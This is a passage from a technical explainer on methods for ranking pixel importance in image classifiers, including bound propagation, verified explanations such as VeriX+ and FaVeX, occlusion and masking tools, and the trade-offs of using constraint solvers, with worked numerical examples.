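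With large enough regions, the nearest label change can lie inside the image's own region, where the linear expression gives its exact distance. The paper could compute this distance for up to 99% of the test images, depending on the dataset. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) also aims to enlarge the regions. The drawback is that computing the distance requires every neuron's coefficients. On DeepCheck's network, computing those takes about 30 times as many multiplications as an ordinary run, and training would have to repeat this at every step.

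Adversarial training has a similar effect without measuring any regions. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, then within a linear region the most the margin can fall is

```
epsilon * (|c_1| + |c_2| + ... + |c_784|)
```

where the c's are the margin's coefficients. Training against such an attacker therefore favours a small sum of absolute coefficients, and penalties on that kind of sum tend to drive many of the terms to almost zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops this into a mathematical explanation of why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps, while ordinary training gives noisy ones.

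Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several kinds of training on ResNet-50, with a small set of photographs:

| Training | Sensitivity of the map | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | – |
| Adversarial | 0.21 | 78% | Extra passes at each step |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.11 | 84% | About 4 times slower |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | None |

The learning rate is the size of the steps that training takes. Larger steps tend to settle on solutions where the loss is flatter as the weights vary, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this makes it flatter as the pixels vary too. Raising the learning rate is a surprisingly easy fix, though they haven't yet tested it on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers. A very stable map can also come from a network that no longer works. When they swapped the ReLU for a smoother function after training, the sensitivity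 fell to 0.00, but the accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

All of these methods produce a new network, so they can't help someone explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, whereas averaging can. Bound propagation, which computes limits on the outputs over a whole neighbourhood, also works on an existing network.

### Which layers keep the exact linear form?

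So far nearly everything has concerned fully connected ReLU networks. Other activation functions made of straight pieces also keep the exact form, but Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, point out that non-linear functions in general don't. Most of the parts of a standard convolutional network qualify:

- A convolution is a weighted sum that uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the coefficient arrays pass through it as before.
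- Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small group. The program copies the winner's coefficients and adds a condition that the winner stays ahead of the others.
- Batch normalisation rescales each value by an average and a spread. During training these depend on the other images in the batch, but afterwards they are fixed numbers, so the step is a multiplication and an addition.
- A skip connection adds two coefficient arrays together.

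Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, treat two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG11 with batch normalisation, as a linear map plus a constant for each photograph. They warn against ignoring the constant. In a small network they trained to redraw pictures of squares, the biases produced most of the square and the linear part only corrected its edges, so a ranking of coefficients would have described only those corrections.

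Transformers commonly contain three steps that break the linear form. The first is GELU, an activation function that multiplies a neuron's sum v by Φ(v), the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Its graph looks like a rounded ReLU with no straight segments. The second is softmax attention, which gives each image patch a weighted average of values from all the patches. Both the weights and the values depend on the pixels, and the step multiplies them together. The third is layer normalisation, which divides a list of values by their spread, which changes with every image.

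Such a network still has a gradient, so one can still compute co, abs and coi. But the resulting expression is only an approximation near the image, and the coi scores and biases no longer add up to the logit.

### Getting a linear form back

One way to restore the sum is to run the transformer once on the image, record the values that depend on the image (every Φ(v), attention weight and spread), and treat them as constants. The remaining operations are additions and multiplications by known numbers, so the logit is exactly a constant plus the sum of each pixel times its coefficient. Golden did this for language models in 2025.

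In a ReLU network, the frozen coefficients equal the gradient, but in a transformer they differ from it. Take a single GELU neuron with a sum of −1:

```
output              = -1 * 0.159 = -0.159
frozen coefficient  =  0.159
true slope          = -0.083
```

The frozen coefficient is positive, but slightly increasing the sum lowers the output. Freezing the attention weights has a similar drawback. A pixel may matter mainly because it increases the weight on another patch, and the frozen coefficients leave out that effect. So they divide the score correctly for this image, but they don't predict what happens when the image changes.

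Attention weights can also be fragile. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the larger learning rate that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise maps made from softmax attention, and could make them less stable. Large steps concentrate the attention on fewer patches, so it can shift more.

The second approach is to build a network that has the form "coefficients times pixels" for every image from the start. B-cos networks do this with a different kind of neuron. Each has a weight vector w of length 1, and its output is

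```
output = |cos(angle between w and x)|^(B-1) * (w . x)
```

where w · x is the usual weighted sum. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear neuron. With B = 2, a neuron gives a large output only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, so training has a reason to shape the weights like patterns in the images. The factor in front is just a number once the image is known, and there are no biases. Stacking such layers therefore gives each logit as a sum of pixel contributions with nothing left over. A vision transformer can take this form too, because an attention layer already outputs an average with weights that depend on the image. The main cost is that somebody has to train the classifier this way, so it is no use for ranking pixels in an ordinary network.

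Even here, the coefficients and the slopes differ. Suppose a B-cos neuron with B = 2 has weights proportional to (1, 2, −1) and receives the image (1, 0.5, 0):

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Contribution | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.12 | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The contributions add up to the output, 0.60, and are equal for x1 and x2. But a small change to x2 has about eight times the effect of the same change to x1, because changing a pixel also changes how well the image aligns with the weights.

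## Which other analyses rank pixels without a solver?

A coefficient gives a pixel's effect only until some neuron switches on or off. Two other kinds of analysis handle larger changes without a constraint solver. Bound propagation lets a pixel vary over a range and computes limits on the network's output. Masking methods cover up pixels, run the network again and record how the output changes.

### Pushing a range through the network

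Interval propagation is the simplest form of bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper bound on its value. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the upper bound. The ReLU then changes any negative bound to zero.

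Take the three-pixel network and the image (1, 0.5, 0) again, and let x1 vary by up to 0.4. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so x1 runs from 0.6 to 1:

```
h1:  sum from  1.6 to  2      output from 1.6 to 2
h2:  sum from -0.5 to -0.1    output 0
h3:  sum from  0.1 to  0.5    output from 0.1 to 0.5

lowest A = 2*1.6 + 0 - 0.5 = 2.7
```

So no value of x1 in this range can push A below 2.7. The true minimum is 3.1, so the bound is correct but loose. It is loose because the calculation combines the lowest h1, at x1 = 0.6, with the highest h3, at x1 = 1, and x1 can't have both values at once. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues give the simplest case of this "dependency problem" in *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*. If x lies between −c and c, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2c to 2c, although x − x is always zero.

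### Sorting pixels by a lower bound

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) turn this calculation into a ranking. For each pixel, their tool, VeriX+, lets that pixel vary by a chosen amount ε, keeps the others fixed, and computes the lower bound of the winning logit. It then sorts the pixels by that bound. Those with the lowest bounds count as the most important, because they may be able to reduce the logit the most. Bound propagation also produces upper bounds, but Wu and colleagues found that the winning logit's lower bound alone gave the most effective order.

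FaVeX, a newer tool by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, changes one step. It sorts by the lower bound of the margin, using whichever rival class gives the smallest one. De Palma and colleagues' reason is that the label depends on the margin, which is also the objection to DeepCheck's scores. Here are both bounds for the three-pixel network, with ε = 0.4:

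| Pixel | Range | Lower bound of A | Lower bound of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 to 1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| x3 | 0 to 0.4 | 1.9 | −1.3 |

VeriX+ would therefore rank x2 first, and FaVeX would rank x3 first. The abs score changed in the same way when computed on the margin instead of the logit.

The margin column comes from subtracting the two classes' weights before computing any bound. A − B is h1 − h2 − 2h3, so for x1 the lowest margin is 1.6 − 0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Bounding the two logits separately would guarantee a margin of only 0.2, since A is at least 2.7 and B is at most 2.5.

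The margin bound of 0.6 is positive, so changing x1 alone can't change the label anywhere between 0.6 and 1. This holds for every activation pattern the range passes through. A coefficient can't prove this, because it doesn't show whether a neuron might switch. Neither can DeepCheck's search, which covers only one activation pattern, or the bound on A, which leaves out B.

A negative bound doesn't prove that the prediction can change, because the bound may be loose. For x2 and x3, the margin bounds are exact. Setting x2 to 0.1 gives a margin of −0.6, and setting x3 to 0.4 gives −1.3, so either change makes the network predict B. Based on x3's coefficient of −5 in the margin, the second change would lower the margin by 2, to −1. The margin falls further than that because h2 switches on when x3 reaches 0.25, which makes the rest of the fall steeper.

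Both the bounds and the order depend on the range. With ε = 0.1, the three margin bounds are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so no single-pixel change of that size can alter the label. The bounds also depend on clipping to valid pixel values. Without clipping, x1 could reach 1.4 at ε = 0.4 and its margin bound would fall to −0.2. The proof would then fail because of impossible pixel values brighter than white.

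The ranking needs one bound computation per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. Interval propagation tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one, so the whole ranking takes roughly as much arithmetic as 1,600 ordinary runs of the network. That is far more than a single backward pass, but still quick on DeepCheck's small network. The computations are independent, and both tools run many of them in parallel.

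### Tighter bounds from straight lines

Interval propagation gives looser bounds as the input range grows. If x1 can take any value from 0 to 1, it computes a lower bound of −0.5 for the margin, although the true minimum is 0.5 and the label never changes.

CROWN, a more precise method that both tools can use, keeps formulas in the pixels where interval propagation keeps only numbers. If a neuron's sum v is always positive or always negative over the range, the ReLU is a straight line there and CROWN needs no approximation. If v can run from a negative value l to a positive value u, CROWN uses one straight line above the ReLU and another below it. The upper line is

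```
u * (v - l) / (u - l)
```

With x1 free between 0 and 1, h1 is always on, while h2 and h3 can each be on or off. Both of their sums run from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives:

```
h1  = 1 + x1
h2 <= 0.5 - 0.5*x1
h3 <= 0.5*x1

A - B = h1 - h2 - 2*h3 >= 0.5 + 0.5*x1
```

The right-hand side is lowest at x1 = 0, where it equals 0.5. Since this is positive, one pass proves that x1 alone cannot change the label of this image. The formulas can prove this, unlike the plain ranges, because they record that h2 is large only when x1 is small and h3 only when x1 is large.

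*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar pair of lines in its verification tool, Neurify. It shows that the upper line is at most −l × u/(u − l) above the ReLU, which is 0.25 for h2 and h3 here. A plain range from 0 to u can be off by as much as u, or 0.5. These differences matter more in deep networks, because the error in the final output grows exponentially with the errors at individual neurons.

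### Is the margin a better target in practice?

VeriX+ and FaVeX rank pixels in order to build verified explanations: they try to discard the least important pixels first, so a better order should leave a smaller explanation. De Palma and colleagues used this to compare the rankings, with the same procedure for discarding pixels in every case. These are the average numbers of pixels left:

| Images | Network | Logit bound (VeriX+ order) | Margin bound, intervals | Margin bound, α-CROWN |
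|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 hidden neurons | 72.1 | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| MNIST | 100 hidden neurons | 77.5 | 82.7 | 102.4 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 247.4 | 254.7 | 289.9 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 429.3 | 456.7 | 552.3 |
| Traffic signs | 20 hidden neurons | 357.3 | 355.5 | 352.3 |
| Traffic signs | 100 hidden neurons | 289.6 | 287.3 | 287.0 |
| Colour photographs | 100 hidden neurons | 222.7 | 221.0 | 204.2 |
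| Colour photographs | Small convolutional | 468.9 | 466.4 | 462.1 |
| Colour photographs | Large convolutional | 735.7 | 729.3 | 733.3 |

(α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that adjusts its lines to make the bound tighter.)

On traffic signs and colour photographs, a margin order always gave the smallest explanations, but they were less than 2% smaller than the logit order's in four of the five cases and about 8% smaller in the fifth. On MNIST, the logit order gave the smallest explanations on three of the four networks. The averages cover 100 images for the networks with 20 or 100 neurons, ten for the small convolutional networks and only three for the large ones, so the smallest differences may be noise.

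The margin ought to be the better target, for the reason De Palma and colleagues give, but this comparison hardly supports it.

Tighter bounds didn't reliably help either. On MNIST, explanations were 11% to 32% larger with the α-CROWN order than with the logit order. De Palma and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a verified explanation allows many pixels to vary together, and an exact measure of one pixel's effect when it varies alone may predict their combined effect no better than a rough estimate does.

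Ranking features separately is provably right for a neural additive model, in which each feature has its own small network and the output is the sum of theirs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) sort the features by how far each can push the output towards a change of label. They prove that a sufficient set stays sufficient when one of its features is swapped for a higher-ranked one from outside the set. The proof relies on the features' effects adding up. In an ordinary image classifier, pixels share neurons and one pixel can switch a neuron that another depends on, so such an order is only a heuristic. Bassan and colleagues also call a verifier to establish their order, though they narrow each feature's limits only until the order is clear.

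### Choosing which range to split

Some verification tools rank inputs for a different purpose. When a bound is too loose to prove anything, ReluVal, an earlier tool by Wang and colleagues, cuts an input's range in half and bounds each half separately. This works well for x1 in the three-pixel network. Interval propagation over the full range from 0 to 1 gave a margin of at least −0.5, but it gives at least 0.5 both from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, which proves that the margin is positive over the full range.

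With many inputs, ReluVal has to choose which range to cut. It picks the input with the most influence, which is the steepest slope the output could have for that input anywhere in the current ranges, multiplied by the width of the input's range. If all three pixels can vary by up to 0.4 at once, the figures for the margin are:

| Pixel | Steepest possible slope | Width of range | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
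| x1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| x2 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| x3 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

ReluVal would split x2's range first, although x3 has the lower margin bound. The range of x2 is twice as wide because x2 can get darker or brighter, while x3 starts at black and can only get brighter. Influence counts the whole range, including the half that makes A more secure. That is reasonable for tightening bounds, but it makes influence a poor substitute for a ranking of the pixels that could change the label.

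Splitting input ranges is also impractical for images, since halving all 784 ranges once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Neurify instead splits hidden neurons into their on and off cases. It ranks neurons rather than pixels, by the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron's input, and splits those with the largest gradients first. It calls a linear solver after each split, but doesn't need one to choose the neuron. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify is 20 times faster than ReluVal on average.

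### Importance over a whole range of inputs

VeriX+ and FaVeX vary one pixel at a time. Abstract feature importance, a measure from Pal and colleagues, lets all features vary together and scores them in one pass. They developed it for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The method writes each feature as a midpoint plus a half-width times a symbol e that ranges from −1 to 1. It carries these symbols through the classifier, adding an error term wherever a step isn't linear. A feature's importance is the absolute value of its symbol's coefficient in the output. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the output is 0.5e₁ − e₂, so the second feature is twice as important as the first.

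The same calculation works on a ReLU network if each uncertain ReLU gets a pair of parallel lines, as in Neurify. For the three-pixel network, with all three pixels free to move by up to 0.4 and the error terms merged into one, it gives:

```
A - B = -0.15 - 0.03*e1 + 1.26*e2 - 1.10*e3 + 0.50*e_error
```

The order is x2, x3, x1, the same as for ReluVal's influence and for the same reason. But x1's score of 0.03 is misleadingly small. Its slope can be as low as −1 or as high as 2, depending on which neurons are on, and these opposite effects nearly cancel in the score. The remainder goes into the error term, which Pal and colleagues deliberately ignore when they rank features. The individual scores therefore carry no guarantee, although the formula as a whole gives guaranteed limits on the margin.

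Pal and colleagues found that their scores correlated much more strongly with the classifier's stability under feature changes than permutation importance did. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. Some of the advantage is expected, because their measure concerns changes to features while permutation importance concerns accuracy.

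Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024), in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, rank the inputs of ordinary programs. They offer two measures. Outcomes is the largest number of different outputs that varying one input can produce, and Range is the largest distance between those outputs. Their example is an aircraft landing alarm that calculates a risk from 0 to 3. The speed can be 1, 2 or 3, and the angle can be good or bad:

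| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good angle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad angle | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Speed matters more by Outcomes because changing it can produce three different risks, while changing the angle can produce only two. But the angle matters more by Range because it can move the risk by 3, while speed can move it by at most 2.

For an image classifier, Outcomes would count the labels that changing one pixel can produce, and Range could measure how far that change moves a margin. Mazzucato and colleagues' analysis works backward from groups of outputs to the inputs that might lead to them, and it never underestimates the true impact. So if it found only one possible label for a pixel, changing that pixel could never change any image's label. They tested the analysis on small programs, so we don't know how close its estimates would be to the true impact for a network.

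Similar proofs exist for networks. Urban's *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* describes an analysis that can prove that a network's predictions don't depend on chosen sensitive inputs. Urban and colleagues applied it with Airbus to a network that estimates aircraft braking distances. Such a proof shows that the function ignores an input everywhere, which is the strongest claim a zero score might stand for. Few pixels would meet this standard, since most matter in some image.

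### Masking one pixel at a time

Unlike the methods so far, which all need the network's weights, occlusion needs only its outputs. It covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. The covered part can be a single pixel, but one pixel rarely makes much difference in a large photograph, so people often cover a patch.

VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, ranked pixels in this way. Wu and colleagues describe two versions, one that sets the pixel to 0 and one that inverts it, replacing a value x with 1 − x. On the three-pixel network, where the original margin is 1, the two versions give very different results:

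| Pixel | Margin with the pixel at 0 | Margin with the pixel inverted |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | −5.5 |

Setting pixels to 0 ranks x2 first and gives x3 no importance, because x3 is already black. Inverting them ranks x3 first and gives x2 no importance, because x2 is mid-grey and inversion leaves it unchanged. Each result is correct for the replacement used, but it proves nothing about the values in between.

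Ordering pixels by occlusion produced larger verified explanations than ordering them by bounds. When Wu and colleagues switched from occlusion to the bound on the winning logit, explanations shrank by 4% to 5% on MNIST and by 17% to 37% on traffic signs and colour photographs. They suspected that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible. That is less likely as a general rule, because the same switch shrank explanations by 13% to 22% on De Palma and colleagues' MNIST networks, with larger pixel changes.

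This doesn't make occlusion a bad measure of importance. Wu and colleagues point out that the explanations concern changes of up to ε, but the occlusion order doesn't depend on ε. They set ε to 5% on MNIST and 1% on the other datasets, while turning a white pixel black is a change of 100%. On three of De Palma and colleagues' four MNIST networks, the occlusion order produced slightly smaller explanations than the α-CROWN margin order.

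### Masking many pixels at once

Covering one pixel at a time also misses pixels that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of a network that outputs 3 whenever at least one of two pixels is white, covering only one of them doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

DeepCover, a tool by Sun, Chockler, Huang and Kroening, covers random sets of pixels instead. It borrows statistical fault localisation from software testing, where engineers run a program on many tests and look for the lines that run mostly in failing tests. DeepCover treats each masked image as a test and each pixel as a line. For every pixel, it counts how often the label survives when the pixel is visible and when it is masked, and a formula turns the counts into a score. One such formula is Ochiai, which for this purpose we can write as

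```
             runs with the pixel visible and the label unchanged
score = ---------------------------------------------------------------
        sqrt(runs with label unchanged * runs with the pixel visible)
```

The score is 1 if the label survives in exactly those runs where the pixel is visible. Here are four runs on the three-pixel network, with black as the mask:

| Run | Visible pixels | Label |
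|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2 | A |
| 2 | x2, x3 | A |
| 3 | x1, x3 | B |
| 4 | x1 | B |

The label stays the same in two runs. x2 is visible in those two runs and no others, so it scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. x3 scores 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, and x1 scores 1/√(2 × 3), or about 0.41.

So x3 ranks above x1, even though masking a black pixel with black does nothing. This is an accident of having only four runs. If we try all eight masks, and count the tie on an all-black image as a lost label, x1 and x3 both score 0.5. A pixel with no effect gets 0.5 here, so that score doesn't mean a pixel is half as important as x2. With the two interchangeable white pixels, trying every mask gives each of them about 0.82 and an irrelevant third pixel about 0.61, so this method finds the pair that single-pixel occlusion missed.

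DeepCover then uses its ranking to look for a small set of pixels that produces the label on its own. It starts from a fully masked image and uncovers pixels in order of rank until the original label returns. On the three-pixel network it would stop after x2, since the image (0, 0.5, 0) gets the label A. This shows that x2 is enough against the masked background, but strict sufficiency requires the label to hold against every possible background. If x1 and x2 keep their values of 1 and 0.5 and x3 rises to 0.4, the network outputs B.

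ReX, DeepCover's successor, replaces the counts with responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. If masking a pixel alone changes the label, its responsibility is 1. If k other pixels have to be masked first, without changing the label themselves, it is 1/(k + 1), using the smallest k that works. If no such k exists, it is 0. The two interchangeable white pixels therefore get 1/2 each. In the three-pixel network, x2 gets 1 and the other two get 0, which avoids the misleading 0.5 for x3. Finding the smallest k would mean trying an enormous number of combinations, so ReX estimates responsibility by masking blocks of the image and dividing the important blocks into smaller ones.

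Both tools treat the network as a black box, so they work as well on a transformer as on a ReLU network. But they use only the network's outputs on the masked images they try, so with a black mask they can't detect that brightening x3 changes the label.

The methods differ in what they need and in what their results guarantee:

| Method | Access needed | Work for a 784-pixel image | Guarantee | A pixel ranks high if |
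|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ order | Weights | 784 bound computations | The winning logit can't fall below the bound | Varying it might lower the winning logit a lot |
| FaVeX order | Weights | 784 bound computations | If the bound is positive, the pixel alone can't change the label within its range | Varying it might lower the margin a lot |
| ReluVal's influence | Weights | One pass forward and one back, with ranges | The slope can't exceed the limit used | The output may be steep across a wide range |
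| Abstract feature importance | Weights | One pass with symbols | None for a single score | The output varies with it when everything varies |
| Single-pixel occlusion | Scores | 784 runs, plus one on the original | Exact for the replacement tried | Replacing it lowers the score |
| DeepCover | Labels | As many runs as the user chooses | None beyond the images tried | The label tends to survive when it is visible |
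| ReX | Labels | Depends on how finely it divides the image | None beyond the images tried | Masking it changes the label, alone or after a few others |

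## What does a constraint solver add, and what does it cost?

A bound on the margin can prove that one pixel, varying alone, can't change the label. But when pixels vary together, hundreds of small effects can add up. Bounds get looser as more pixels vary, and are often too loose to prove anything. A constraint solver can go further by splitting neurons into on and off cases until it finds either a proof that the label holds or an image that changes it. DeepCheck used its solver on one or two pixels within a single activation pattern. Later tools handle hundreds of pixels and every pattern those pixels can reach.

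### Fixing some pixels and freeing the rest

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, give a definition that VeriX+ and FaVeX share. A set E of pixels is a verified explanation for an image x if the following holds:

```
for every image x' with
    x'_j = x_j                for each pixel j in E
    |x'_j - x_j| <= epsilon   for every other pixel
x' gets the same label as x
```

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 lets the other pixels take any value, which is strict sufficiency. A smaller ε gives a weaker guarantee. The full set of 784 pixels is always a valid explanation because it leaves no pixels to vary. An explanation therefore has to be small to be useful. Wu and colleagues call an explanation optimal if also freeing any one of its pixels would let the label change.

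VeriX finds such a set with a deletion algorithm, which goes through the pixels from least to most important:

```
free, explanation = [], []
for pixel in order:
    if label_can_change(free + [pixel]):
        explanation.append(pixel)
    else:
        free.append(pixel)
```

The function `label_can_change` is a call to the solver, with all the listed pixels varying by up to ε at once. On the three-pixel network, with the image (1, 0.5, 0) and ε = 0.4, the algorithm takes three steps:

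| Pixels allowed to vary | Can the label change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | No, the margin is at least 1 | x1 is free |
| x1, x2 | Yes, at (1, 0.1, 0) | x2 stays fixed |
| x1, x3 | Yes, at (1, 0.5, 0.4) | x3 stays fixed |

The explanation is therefore x2 and x3, even though x3 is black and coi ranks it last. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found many background pixels in the explanations for a fully connected network on MNIST. In an image of a 2, some pixels on the left and in the middle must stay black to rule out a 0 or a 3.

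One pass over the pixels is enough because if freeing a pixel lets the label change, freeing it later, when at least as many other pixels are free, would too. For each pixel that stays fixed, the solver also returns an image with a different label, so the user can see what that pixel helps to prevent.

### The order decides which explanation comes out

An optimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest one. Suppose a network outputs 3 exactly when pixel p is white or pixels q and r are both white, and all three are white in the image. If the algorithm tries p first, it frees p and then has to keep q and r. If it tries q and r first, it frees both and keeps only p. Both explanations are optimal by the definition, but the first is twice as large.

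The order can also change which pixels appear in the explanation. With ε = 0.15, neither x2 nor x3 can change the label of the three-pixel image alone, but together they can lower the margin to −0.35, so one of them has to stay fixed. The VeriX+ order, based on the winning logit, frees x3 and keeps x2, while the FaVeX order, based on the margin, does the reverse. The solver can prove either answer correct, so its proof doesn't show which pixel mattered more.

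Wu and colleagues compared VeriX's occlusion order with 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The occlusion order almost always gave a smaller explanation, and often a much smaller one. On the traffic-sign network with 100 hidden neurons, De Palma and colleagues got explanations averaging 852 of 1,024 pixels with VeriX's order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. The VeriX+ order also cut the average time from 117 to 26 seconds, with the same solver and search.

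### How much of this needs a solver?

The deletion algorithm also works with bound propagation alone. If the bounds can't settle a question, the algorithm keeps the pixel fixed to be safe. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain pixels that a solver could have freed. Wu and colleagues tried both methods, which gives a direct measure of what the solver adds:

| Images | Order | Solver | Bounds only |
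|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Occlusion | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 330.8 pixels, 106 s |
| MNIST | Random | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 467.4 pixels, 100 s |
| Traffic signs | Occlusion | 357.0 pixels, 854 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Traffic signs | Random | 383.5 pixels, 814 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

With the occlusion order on MNIST, the solver made explanations 45% smaller and took about 65% longer. Using a sensible order instead of a random one made them 39% smaller, so the order mattered nearly as much as the solver. On traffic signs, the solver and the order each made a difference of only about 7%. The pixel changes allowed there were much smaller, with ε at 0.5% compared with 5% on MNIST, and Wu and colleagues think bounds are usually precise enough for changes that small.

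### Speeding up the search

VeriX calls the solver at least once per pixel, and each call is an NP-complete problem. The headline results for VeriX+ are explanations 38% smaller on traffic signs and 90% less time on MNIST. Wu and colleagues tested the components separately, so we can see where each gain came from. The table shows averages for two convolutional networks, with the changes added in turn:

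| Version | Time on MNIST | Size on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 439.2 s | 569.0 pixels |
| Check the likeliest rival classes first | 398.9 s | 569.0 pixels |
| Add binary search | 46.3 s | 569.0 pixels |
| Add the order from bound propagation | 42.0 s | 355.8 pixels |
| Use QuickXplain in place of binary search | 47.4 s | 355.3 pixels |

Binary search produced most of the time saving. It checks whether a batch of consecutive pixels in the order can vary together, and splits the batch in half only if they can't. A single call can therefore free hundreds of pixels. The pixels keep their order, so the explanation doesn't change. QuickXplain, an older algorithm, also works with batches but can handle them in a different order, which sometimes makes the explanation a few pixels smaller.

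Nearly all of the size reduction came from the new order, which needs no solver. The order also saved time, particularly on traffic signs, where the average with binary search fell from 394 to 251 seconds. This makes sense because a good order puts irrelevant pixels next to each other, so one call can free many of them.

The size of a verified explanation can also help detect wrong labels. On a fully connected MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct labels and 399 for wrong ones. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot wrong labels from explanation size and the network's confidence, using equal numbers of right and wrong labels. It was 82% accurate on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs.

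### When the solver runs out of time

FaVeX makes the search even faster. On the traffic-sign network with 100 hidden neurons, De Palma and colleagues measured an average of 688 seconds when testing pixels one at a time and 477 with binary search. FaVeX took 30 seconds and gave explanations of the same average size.

Reusing the solver's earlier splits of neurons into on and off cut the time from 477 seconds to 275, because each question differs only slightly from the last. A faster search for counterexamples cut it to 55. FaVeX starts from the image that came closest to changing the label in the previous question, and uses gradients to adjust only the newly freed pixels. If this finds a changed label, the solver isn't needed for that question. The rest of the speedup came from abandoning binary search once a single pixel fails, because later batches rarely succeed.

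These are the average times per MNIST image:

| Network | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 48 seconds |
| Small convolutional | About 25,000 | 10 minutes |
| Large convolutional | About 230,000 | 74 minutes |

The two convolutional networks were specially trained to be easier to verify, but the solver still couldn't answer many of the questions about them within its 60-second limit. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation when the solver runs out of time. Explanations for the large MNIST network averaged 452 pixels and took about four hours per image. The solver found no counterexample for any of those pixels, so nobody could tell which ones needed to be there.

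De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups:

- *Invariants* are the pixels that the solver has proved can vary together without changing the label.
- *Counterfactuals* are pixels for which it found a change of label.
- *Unknowns* are pixels on which it ran out of time.

FaVeX also lets the unknowns vary in later questions, which enlarges the search space and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three MNIST images, the explanations grew slightly, to 457 pixels, but 207 of those were now counterfactuals, and the time fell from four hours to 74 minutes.

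Under the new definition, a counterexample may require changing unknown pixels as well as invariant ones, so it doesn't show that the counterfactual pixel would be needed if the unknowns stayed fixed. The fixed set still guarantees the label, but which of its pixels count as counterfactual and which as unknown depends partly on the solver and its time limit.

### Letting gradients choose the neurons

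Another way to save work is to include fewer neurons in the problem given to the solver. *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2020) uses gradients to choose those neurons. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients, but its explanations are formulas instead of sets of pixels.

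In their simplest version, the encoding fixes every neuron in the state it has for the image and adds those states to the explanation as conditions. On the three-pixel network, one formula of this kind joins the path condition (h1 and h3 on, h2 off) to the condition that A beats B:

```
-x1 + 4*x2 - 5*x3 > 0
```

Every image that satisfies both gets the label A. The inequality shows that x3 can brighten without changing the label if x2 brightens enough to compensate, which a list of fixed pixels can't express. The formula comes from DeepCheck's coefficients, so it doesn't need a solver, but it covers only one linear region.

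The mixed version lets some neurons change state. A gradient-based attack first finds a similar image with a different label. The encoding fixes the neurons whose states match in both images and leaves the others undecided. The solver must then prove that the original image can't get another label, and a procedure called Craig interpolation extracts a more general condition from the proof. The whole explanation takes one main query, compared with hundreds for VeriX.

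Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each. An encoding with no neurons fixed stopped producing explanations once networks reached about four layers. Fixing every neuron worked best on traffic signs and medical data but ran into time limits on deeper networks for MNIST and colour photographs. The mixed version was usually the fastest or second fastest. VeriX was much slower on images and slightly faster only on a heart-attack dataset with 13 inputs.

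Surprisingly, fixing neurons didn't narrow the explanations. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the formulas with every neuron fixed covered everything covered by those with none fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that generalising is easier inside one region. However, their comparison used an interpolation setting that stays close to the original input, so it doesn't show that one region contains most of the inputs that keep their label. The formulas can also take up megabytes, so a person needs further tools to make sense of them.

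### A proof about the most sensitive pixels

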